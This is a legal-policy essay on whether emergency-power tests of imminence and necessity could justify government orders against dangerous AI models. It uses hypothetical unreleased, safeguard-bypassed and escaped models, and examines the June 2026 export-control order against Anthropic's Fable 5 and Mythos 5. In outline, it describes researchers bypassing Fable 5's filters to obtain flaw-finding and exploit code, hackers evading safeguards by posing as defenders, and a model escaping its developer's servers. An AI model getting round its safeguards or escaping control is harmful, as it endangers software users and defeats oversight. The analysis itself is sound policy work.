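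The bypassed model is much more likely to meet the standard. The weakness exists now, millions of people can reach the model, and criminals do attack hospitals, though nobody has caught one using this method. As in the British case, an attack could come without warning. It is unclear how probable the harm has to be. In the invented hospital example, a public bypass led to a 3.24% chance of serious harm over 30 days, or about 1.5% over the two weeks needed for a fix if the risk was the same every day. While the method stayed private, the figure would be below 0.1%. A judge might accept 1.5% as a "reasonable prospect" of serious harm under the waste law, but would find it harder to say that the harm "could reasonably be expected" before the fix arrived, as the workplace law requires.

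In the escaped model case, the break-in is over, and *Meghrig* excludes a danger that has passed. If the developer could show that it had shut down every copy and closed every route back in, the case would resemble *Meghrig*, where the soil under the restaurant had already been cleaned up. But the developer does not know this yet. The case is closer to the one in Maine, where there were many signs of harm but nobody had confirmed it, and a similar order would be sensible. A judge could require the developer to pay for an independent search and keep the affected servers offline until the search was finished. An order to shut down the developer's other models would need some evidence that they could escape in the same way.

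## Necessity, and whether it can take the place of imminence

Nobody can say whether or when an unreleased model will hurt anyone, so an official who has to prove imminence will usually fail. The official might do better under a test of necessity, which requires showing that nothing milder than an emergency order would prevent the harm. Britain and Canada both wrote such a test into their emergency statutes, and Canadian judges have had to apply theirs.

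### Existing law that is too slow or too weak

The United Kingdom's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Section 21 requires that an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is "about to occur". The regulations must also be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it, and the need for them must be urgent.

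The definition of an emergency in section 19 loosens the requirement that one be "about to occur". An emergency includes any "event or situation which threatens serious damage" to human welfare, and a situation can qualify if it "may cause" deaths, illness or disruption of health services. So the threatening situation must be imminent, but the damage can come later. A public model with broken safeguards might count as an emergency before anyone had used it to attack a hospital. A court might resist that reading, because Parliament would hardly have needed the words "about to occur" if every dangerous situation were already an emergency. The danger can also begin inside or outside the country, so the British government would not face the problem that IEEPA has with models made at home.

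The Act's necessity test is also lenient. Even if ministers could make the same order under an ordinary statute, they may use the emergency power if relying on that statute, or finding out whether they could, would risk serious delay. They may also use it if the statute "might be insufficiently effective", which lets them pass over a law that would probably work.

The limits on the regulations themselves are firmer. Their effect must be proportionate to the emergency, and they must respect rights under the European Convention. They lapse after 30 days, or sooner if both Houses of Parliament do not approve them within seven days of ministers laying them. The government could also suspend some of those rights, but only as far as the situation strictly required. Britain's detention of foreign terrorism suspects failed that test even though the judges accepted that there was an emergency.

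Canada's Emergencies Act is stricter about when the government may act. It defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that "cannot be effectively dealt with under any other law of Canada". The situation must also either seriously endanger Canadians in a way that exceeds the provinces' capacity or authority, or seriously threaten the government's ability to preserve the country's sovereignty, security and territory. The cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe these conditions are met. Under the older War Measures Act, the cabinet's proclamation was "conclusive evidence" of a war or insurrection, much as the president's judgement was conclusive in *Martin v. Mott*. Parliament replaced that law in 1988 because governments had abused it.

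### Canada's emergency of 2022

In early 2022, protesters against COVID-19 restrictions and Justin Trudeau's government occupied downtown Ottawa for about three weeks, many of them in large trucks. Others blocked border crossings, including one at Coutts, Alberta. On 14 February the government used the Emergencies Act for the first time (Bronskill 2026, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*). The government banned some gatherings, compelled towing firms to help and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. Banks froze about 257 accounts, and police cleared the Ottawa streets within a week. The government ended the emergency on 23 February.

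The Act requires an inquiry after every use. Paul Rouleau, the appeal judge who led the Public Order Emergency Commission, concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the "very high threshold" for using it. But he did not find the factual basis overwhelming, and CPAC's *The Commission's Report* quotes him as accepting that "reasonable & informed people" could disagree.

Judge Richard Mosley of the Federal Court (2024) did disagree, eleven months later. He found that the police outside Ottawa had managed with the Criminal Code and other existing laws, and that nobody had shown that the whole country needed special measures. According to The Hub, a Canadian news site, both judges thought that poor leadership and communication had hampered the Ottawa police. Rouleau thought such a breakdown could mean that existing law was unable to handle the crisis. Mosley replied that the government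 cannot use the Act "because it is convenient, or because it may work better than other tools".

The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) unanimously upheld Mosley's ruling in January. Its three judges accepted that ministers in a crisis cannot check every statute before acting. But the Ottawa police were short of officers, and the emergency regulations did not provide more. The head of the national police had told the public safety minister's office that officers had "not yet exhausted all available tools". At Coutts, police had already made arrests and seized weapons under ordinary law.

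Government lawyers argued that ministers did not have to wait for violence to break out. The Federal Court of Appeal accepted that this could be a valid consideration, but only if ministers already had compelling and credible information that a threat existed. Apart from the weapons at Coutts, it found mostly speculation. Canada's intelligence service had concluded that the protests did not meet the legal definition of a security threat. Ministers were free to disagree, but they acted before anyone had produced the second assessment that a senior official had requested. Lawyers also could not supply the missing reasons later. They told the court that soldiers might have lacked the training to help, but the cabinet had not given that explanation when it decided.

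A government that restricted an AI model under a similar law would have to record at the time why ordinary measures were inadequate. If its own testers had found no serious danger, it would also have trouble explaining why it had ignored them.

The Canadian ruling is useful but imperfect evidence of what a necessity test can do. Two Canadian courts enforced such a test, which is notable because courts have usually shown "reflexive deference" to declarations of emergency, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency*. But the appeal judges also found no threat to national security, and that finding alone would have defeated the government.

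The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, so it may also reverse the lower courts. In The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), the government accuses those courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight". That is a fair worry about decisions made in a hurry, but it is less convincing here because the police chief's message and the intelligence service's view both predated the declaration.

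The part of the Act that Canada used would not fit most AI cases because it requires a threat of serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose. That rules out ordinary criminals and probably an escaped model. Another part covers real or imminent accidents and might fit an escaped model better.

### Questions for an AI order

A necessity test compares an AI order with the mildest measure that would work. The results differ a good deal across the three invented cases.

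| Question | Unreleased model | Bypassed model | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the developer fix the fault? | It can keep the model locked away while it improves the safeguards | Yes, in about two weeks | Perhaps, but it cannot yet confirm that it has |
| Would a narrower restriction work? | A duty to give notice before any release | A temporary block on requests related to hacking | Keeping the affected servers offline |
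| Do comparable models remain available? | Perhaps not, if this is the first with the ability | Probably | This matters little, because the danger is the intrusion itself |
| When should the order end? | When outside testers find that the safeguards work | When the fix passes outside tests | When an independent search finds no remaining copy or way in |

A developer may be able to fix a fault but refuse to. The Canadian judges held that a province's unwillingness to act does not prove that it is unable to, because provinces are entitled to make their own decisions. A company has no similar right to leave the public in danger, so its refusal should count in the government's favour. Even then, ordering the company to fix the fault would be less drastic than a shutdown.

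Narrower restrictions also have drawbacks. A block on all hacking requests would stop hospital security staff who might use the same model to find flaws in their software before criminals do. The government might do better to exempt organisations whose identity the developer has checked.

Officials may be tempted to skip the question about comparable models, because the answer can make a drastic order look pointless. In the invented hospital example, a public bypass led to a 3.24% chance of serious harm within 30 days. Suppose the government shut the model down, but two-thirds of that risk came from people who would switch to another model. The chance of harm would still be about 2.2%, and millions of users would have lost the service. FAR.AI cheaply bypassed the safeguards on two leading models, which suggests that switching is realistic. The government could restrict every comparable model,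 but it would then have to justify a much larger measure.

An order against one model becomes harder to justify over time. If competitors reach the same ability in six months, an order that allowed time to patch software in January may achieve very little by July.

An order therefore needs an end date as well as a condition for lifting it, because an order that lasted until the developer had ruled out every danger might never end. The Cato Institute has proposed that American emergency declarations expire within 20 days, or a similarly brief period, unless Congress approves them. Twenty days would be long enough for the two-week repair in the bypassed model case.

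An American president would easily meet one part of even the Canadian test. Congress has passed no general law on dangerous models, so there is often no "other law" that could deal with one. But necessity only limits powers that the legislature has granted. The Civitas Institute, a think tank, argues that the president currently has no legal basis for vetting models before release, and that "public anxiety does not excuse any presidential act".

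### The captive and the kidnapper

The British and Canadian laws require an urgent situation as well as necessity. Some philosophers and criminal lawyers think necessity should be enough, at least in self-defence.

Critics of the imminence requirement often use the example of a captive whose kidnapper plans to kill her in a week. He brings her food each morning, and today he has carelessly put down his knife. If she could use force only against an imminent attack, she would have to wait until he came to kill her, when she would probably have no chance. The criminal-law scholar Paul Robinson used a case like this to argue that the legal test should be whether the defender needs to act now, even if the attack will come later.

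The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal laws, moves in this direction. It permits force that a person believes is "immediately necessary" for protection against unlawful force "on the present occasion". The need to act must be immediate, but the blow can be a little way off. (The words about the present occasion presumably limit how far.)

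On this view, imminence is only evidence of necessity. There is usually time to call the police about an attack that is a month away, but seldom about one that is seconds away. If nobody can call the police in either case, the difference in timing shouldn't matter.

Kimberly Kessler Ferzan rejected this view in *Defending Imminence* (2004), an article about both battered women who kill their abusers and the invasion of Iraq. She argued that self-defence is a response to aggression, and that an imminent attack is what makes someone an aggressor. Suppose a man tells his friends that he will shoot his neighbour next month, and the police dismiss the threat. Killing him tonight might be the neighbour's only reliable protection. But the man has not attacked anyone and may still change his mind, so the neighbour would be killing him for something he is only predicted to do.

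The captive is a poor counterexample to Ferzan's view because kidnapping is already an attack, and the Model Penal Code separately allows deadly force against it. If the kidnapper had only announced his plan from across town, far fewer people would think the intended victim was justified in killing him a week beforehand.

Ferzan's argument matters most for measures that kill people. It gives a good reason why test results alone could not justify bombing a foreign data centre, even if bombing were the only way to stop the model. It applies less to an order that delays a product, since such an order need not treat the developer as an aggressor. That kind of order is closer to quarantine. Health officials can isolate a traveller who has done nothing wrong if the traveller has a dangerous infection that could spread. But an unreleased model is more like a germ stored in a locked freezer, which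 can't spread while it stays there.

David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), treated imminence mainly as a sign of how probable an attack is. He would let a threatened state strike early at a rogue state that had a violent ideology, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to do harm. But he opposed a general right of preventive war, because two rivals in an arms race could each claim it and wars would become much more common. His reasoning suggests that legislators should consider what any AI trigger for emergency powers would let a careless or partisan government do, as well as how a sensible one would use it.

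Michael Walzer proposed a different replacement for imminence in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Under his test, a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. He thought Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 met this test, although he doubted that Egypt had meant to start the war.

Walzer's concern about waiting resembles the last-window reading, but he also required intent and preparation. The unreleased model would meet neither requirement. In the bypassed model case, criminals' general hostility to hospitals is some evidence of intent, and the case would be much stronger if police found a gang testing the method on hospital software. Walzer's test suits the escaped model less well because no person intended the break-in, but the government does have evidence of an actual intrusion, which is better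 than evidence of preparation.

### Dropping the requirement for AI

The captive's problem has a close equivalent in AI. Suppose a developer will post a model's weights online tomorrow, and tests show that the model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Making and using the weapon would take about a year. If imminence depends on time alone, the government could not block the release, because the attack would be too far off. It could act in a year, when the attack was near, but by then thousands of people would have copies that no order could recall.

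Officials may also get less warning of harm from AI than of an invasion. Troops take weeks to mass on a border, while an attack on a hospital's computers could take minutes, and officials might see no preparation. If the damage were irreversible, as with a lethal epidemic, the government could not rely on learning from the first disaster.

Officials would also have to forecast when the harm would come, and their record is not encouraging. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The government foresaw roughly the right kind of disaster but missed an essential detail. A law that allows preventive action only on the basis of such forecasts may therefore stop very little harm.

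Defenders of the imminence requirement have a good reply about the posted weights. The release is scheduled for tomorrow, so the last-window reading already covers it, and the government can order a hold without abandoning the requirement. Defenders would object to the same order against a model with no release date. They can also use the pandemic example to support their own position, because if officials forecast badly, they will also predict disasters that never happen.

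Suppose officials test 100 new models, two of which would cause a disaster if nobody intervened. The test catches both but also wrongly flags a tenth of the other 98, so about ten of the twelve flagged models are harmless. If officials issued an order against every flagged model, about five in six orders would be mistakes. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

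Whether so many mistakes are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 did little. Ten needless two-week holds would be worth accepting to prevent two disasters, but ten needless shutdowns lasting years would be far harder to defend. An imminence requirement would avoid most of these mistakes, but it might also delay action against the two dangerous models until it was too late.

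Another reason to keep the imminence requirement is that officials could call almost any capability a threat. A model that gets better at chemistry also gets better at explaining poisons, and one that can repair software can usually find flaws to exploit. A necessity requirement excludes some of these claims, because banning one model does little good if ten others can do the same. But it offers little protection to a developer whose competitors have no comparable model.

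A necessity test also depends on somebody checking the government's answers. Somin (2026) complains in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* that presidents have "all too often" tried to turn emergency powers into blank checks. Canada's courts did check, but the first ruling came almost two years after a nine-day emergency. With a similar delay, a two-week order against a model would expire long before a court ruled on it. But an imminence test is no easier to enforce after the fact, so the delay is a reason for quick review rather than for preferring imminence. The British rule that both Houses must approve regulations within seven days would help with either test.

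Powers can also outlast the reasons for them, as the US emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis has. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that AI poses real risks to national security but worries that the government's response could lead to "self-entrenching power concentration". Supporters of a necessity test can answer that powers should expire automatically, but this works only if renewal is difficult. American presidents need only publish a notice each year to renew an emergency, whereas British ministers who make new regulations have to win both votes again.

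### Emergency powers before an emergency

Frazier warned in October 2026 that fears about AI could normalise emergency powers before any emergency occurs. The warning covers both state and federal officials. Frazier helps lead a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas and became a research fellow at the Cato Institute in February (Cato Institute, 2026).

As a precaution, Anthropic already treats its most capable models as having reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons. If that were enough to justify an emergency order, officials could issue one for nearly every major release. They could then regulate the industry through a series of emergency orders without Congress deciding how it wanted AI regulated. Including state officials makes the problem worse, since fifty governors could reach different conclusions about the same model.

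Frazier regards the danger as real. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier 2024) examines how state governments could keep functioning after an AI emergency and what powers their legislatures might need. His critics could cite this work to argue that if an AI disaster might disrupt the governments that would have to respond, it seems reckless to withhold emergency powers until it has begun. They could add that an emergency does not have to start with an injury, since nobody thinks officials must wait for a dam to burst before they evacuate the valley.

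In reply to the first point, governments can prepare without using emergency powers on anyone. They can plan for the succession of officials, stockpile medicines and pass ordinary laws while there is time. The dam example is harder for Frazier's side to answer, but engineers who order an evacuation have usually seen cracks or rising water. Knowing that a dam holds enough water to drown the valley would not be enough to justify an evacuation.

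In the unreleased model case, a ban would fail even without the imminence requirement. The developer hasn't decided to release the model, so a duty to give 30 days' notice would leave the government time to act, and a ban would be unnecessary. Dropping imminence would matter more once the developer announced that it would post the weights, but even then a short hold would be much easier to defend than a permanent ban. The government could show that it needed the hold on the day before the release. To justify a permanent ban, it would have to show that no safeguard, vaccine or software patch would ever make the model safe enough to publish.

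## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days. No other capability finding has yet led the US government to take a widely available model offline.

The facts closely resemble the bypassed model case. A great many people could use the model, researchers had found a way past its safeguards, no misuse was known, and a fix took about two weeks. But the government used export-control law, which does not require a danger to be imminent, instead of declaring an emergency.

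### From voluntary review to a licence requirement

Ten days earlier, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he gave officials 60 days to design a framework for reviewing powerful models. Developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

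Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, when officials had barely started on the framework. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that block hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

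Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June. They gave no details and asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, a source close to the company told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also sent a letter requiring Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned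 of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night.

On 26 June Lutnick eased the order, letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. This makes sense if officials cared more about who was using a model than about what it would refuse to do. Otherwise it looks backwards, since the bypass concerned Fable 5, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to begin with.

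Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter against the bypass. It had also promised to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its promises. The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government, complains in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and offered no hearing or appeal.

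### Legal grounds without imminence

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a stated export. The Commerce Department does not publish these letters. It has sent them fairly regularly to American companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The chip designer Nvidia received some in 2025. Lutnick's letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

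He cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, the 2018 statute on exports of civilian technology with military uses. It lets the commerce secretary control exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including through interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required". The other was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a regulation of the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It lets BIS require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence services in China, Russia, Venezuela or certain other countries will get hold of an item or benefit from it. BIS reviews applications for these licences with a presumption of denial, so requiring one is close to prohibiting the export.

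Neither ground requires an emergency, an injury or an impending attack. "Unacceptable" describes how much risk the government will tolerate, and an official could reasonably refuse to tolerate a small chance of very grave harm years away. A capability finding could therefore be enough if there were also some reason to think a listed country's military intelligence might use the model.

Congress wrote necessity into ECRA, but only in its opening section, the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy*. That section provides for export controls "only to the extent necessary" to protect national security or advance foreign policy, and only after "full consideration" of their effect on the American economy. A court might treat this as general guidance rather than a condition for each letter. Still, Anthropic released the models on a Tuesday and received the letter that Friday, so officials had at most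 three days to consider the economic effects of withdrawing them.

Another problem with the interim-control ground is that section 4817 applies to technology the government has already identified as emerging or foundational, through a process that involves several departments and public comment. Informing one company is a quick way to restrict a listed technology, but the wording gives the secretary no evident power to skip the listing. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that the June order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he contrasted is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments help to review. He is probably right about the military-intelligence regulation, which requires only a notice, but that does not answer the objection about section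 4817.

Section 4817 also bars the secretary from controlling anything that IEEPA's exemptions protect, including informational materials. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the export regulations as lacking this exemption. That seems right for the military-intelligence regulation but wrong for interim controls. If the government relied on section 4817 alone, a court would therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's answers are informational materials.

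The military-intelligence regulation avoids those difficulties but fits the letter's worldwide scope badly, because the letter also covers people with no role in military intelligence, such as a Canadian office worker. The government's best answer is that a Russian intelligence officer in Moscow could easily use a false name and an account that appeared to be in Toronto. That is a fair reason to look beyond the listed countries, but the same officer could just as easily pose as an American, and Lutnick's letter did not restrict Americans. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using that risk to justify a licence requirement for every foreign person.

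### Whether using a model is an export

Does Anthropic export anything if someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5? The question goes to a server, the model writes an answer, and the server sends it back. The model stays on the server, and the user never sees its weights or code.

The government first has to show that the model is something export law controls. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. ECRA defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. A Biden rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation, but needed a very similar one for its own order a year later.

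Law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested getting around this by treating each answer as technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. The theory could work for detailed instructions for building a controlled weapon, for example. The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

The department's own past advice is the bigger obstacle. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software on somebody else's servers is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked the power. This is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes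 pass a law just to remove doubt.

For foreigners inside the United States, the government relied on the idea of a "deemed export". An engineer in California who shows controlled source code to a Russian colleague has legally exported it to Russia. But the engineer must actually release the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. The government could answer that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed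 export. The analogy is legally sound, though distillation may be a much more practical way of copying than reconstructing code by hand.

The deemed-export theory is strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. But on 26 June, Lutnick exempted the company's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5, while most foreign customers stayed blocked. The exemption was probably sensible policy, since Anthropic needed its staff to fix the problem, but it left the restriction mainly on people to whom the theory applied least well.

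A court could have settled some of these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Legion argued that it exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and violated other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic did not sue. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on the merits, so the department remains free to use the same legal theory to restrict another model.

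### What the bypass exposed

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. On the administration's account, Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic brushed off the government's concerns. Officials thought the company could have avoided the order by taking them seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix anything and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. (The two sides could not even agree on whether its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat that day.)

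Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It said the flaws that Fable 5 found were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. When it later tested several of those models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all identified the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small and much older Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of the flaws. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

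Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, since it had just filed confidentially to go public and investors valued it at more than $900 billion. But its test results are probably accurate, because it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and either could have contradicted a false account.

They don't fully answer the administration, though. If the method switched off Fable 5's filters altogether, Amazon's researchers might have been able to get more than they asked for. Anthropic replies that the bypass did not go that far. It had deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, so that a user who tricked them slightly would reach only the harmless ones. In its view, the Amazon method did no more than this and exposed nothing that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 could do. The administration's officials claimed the opposite, and the case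 for the order depends largely on which side was right.

In a letter dated 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, put twelve questions to Lutnick (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked for the factual basis of the military-intelligence risk and the names of everyone who had helped with the technical evaluation. They wanted to know whether other models, including ones anyone can download, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested them all by the same standard. They also asked whether the department had invited Anthropic to fix the problem before sending the order, and what would persuade the department to lift the restriction.

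Kessler testified to the committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

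According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say when they reached that view. If it was before 12 June, the department acted against the advice of its own testers, much as the Canadian cabinet in 2022 acted despite its intelligence service's assessment. If it was afterwards, officials may have made a reasonable mistake based on the information they had.

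### How the order fares under stricter tests

If Trump had instead declared an emergency under IEEPA, he would have needed an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, and an American model is hard to describe that way. But Lutnick's letter concerned foreign intelligence services, and there was some evidence that such services would use a model like this. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay critical of the order, cites the episode as proof that hackers can get round safeguards by posing as defenders. The episode is also about the best public evidence for the government's side, because it shows intent as well as ability.

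A court would therefore probably have accepted that the threat was at least partly foreign. Whether it was also unusual and extraordinary depends on what the bypass gave access to. Easy access to Mythos 5's abilities would have qualified in June 2026, when Anthropic considered the model better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, but access to something Haiku 4.5 could already do would not have. Judges usually defer to a president on such questions, so Trump might well have won on this point and then had to defend the measure against IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

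He would also have had to publish a declaration and report to Congress. Lutnick's letter became public only because Anthropic announced it and journalists obtained copies.

The order is harder to justify on the last-window reading, because Anthropic served Fable 5 over the internet and had not released its weights. The company could withdraw the model on any day, and did so within hours of the letter. If it had been about to post the weights online, Friday evening might have been the last chance to act. But it wasn't, so the government could have waited until Monday and had the same power to stop the model.

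Waiting carried a risk, because a hostile intelligence service that learned the method on Saturday could have found flaws in important software and kept that knowledge after the model went offline. But by that reasoning, every day that a capable model is available is a last chance to prevent harm. The government would need evidence that someone hostile had the method or was close to getting it. The public accounts mention only Amazon and other companies that were testing the model, although the government may have known more.

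Necessity was harder for the government to show, partly because it gave Anthropic so little notice. Officials first contacted the company about the problem on the Friday they sent the letter. If the company did brush them off, that counts in the government's favour, and an official complained to Fox Business that Anthropic had known what the administration expected of this release. Even so, being reluctant for a few hours is very different from refusing to repair the fault.

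The short deadline also made the order affect far more people than its terms covered. Lutnick restricted only foreigners' access, but Anthropic had no way to block them separately within 90 minutes, so it shut the models down. Millions of Americans lost a product that the department had no power under export law to keep from them. Given a few weeks, Anthropic might have found a way to block only foreigners. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, it changed its privacy policy during the episode so that it could collect data on users' citizenship.

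The government eventually accepted a fix far narrower than a shutdown. By Anthropic's own measurement, its new filter blocks the method in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and the company expects any information that gets through to be too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that method and doesn't show how well the filter would work against a new one. The filter also interrupts more ordinary programming work than before. It is still a good result, and it left nearly all of the model's uses intact.

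In fairness to Lutnick, the new filter did not exist on 12 June, so the order should be compared with what Anthropic could have done that weekend. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic sends it to the less capable Opus 4.8. The company might have widened the filters to send all software security requests to Opus 4.8 while it worked on a better solution. That would have annoyed programmers, but much less than losing the model did. Nobody has shown that the department considered this option.

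Including Mythos 5 in the order is especially hard to justify. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5, whereas Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected partners, who used it to defend software. Project Glasswing had already identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. If the government feared attacks on American networks, cutting off people who were repairing those networks could have increased the danger. Concern about foreign staff at the partner companies might explain the decision, but the 26 June letter exempted the foreign staff of approved partners too.

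Comparable models also stayed available. The department did not restrict GPT-5.5, which had taken over AISI's simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. It could not have recalled Kimi K2.7, which would presumably be easier for a Chinese intelligence officer to obtain than an American model. If those models could do everything the bypass allowed, the order barely changed what a foreign intelligence service could do. But if the bypass gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, those models were poor substitutes, and 18 days without Fable 5 might have given defenders some useful time.

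Lutnick set no end date and no condition for lifting the order. It lasted two and a half weeks, which is tolerable for guarding against a serious attack, even if the alarm later proves false. But he did not know on 12 June that it would be short, and "until further notice" could have meant years. On the public evidence, the order was not necessary in the form it took. A hold of two or three weeks on Fable 5's security-related functions would have been much easier to defend.

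### Motive and the missing evidence

Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures against the company "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But in September a divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different rule, as Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported. Both cases concern government purchasing, so neither shows why Lutnick sent the June letter.

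There is some evidence that the order was not motivated by a grudge. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had agreed to this at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Only Anthropic received an order with penalties attached, but it was also the only company known to have released a model of this kind to the public before someone reported a bypass.

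The episode has changed what "voluntary" means in Trump's executive order. S&P Global reports that when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict a model if they stayed outside the voluntary process. The executive order's disclaimer does not strictly rule out such restrictions, because it only denies that the order itself authorises compulsory licensing. A developer deciding whether to offer its next model for review will probably pay more attention to what happened to Fable 5 than to the disclaimer.

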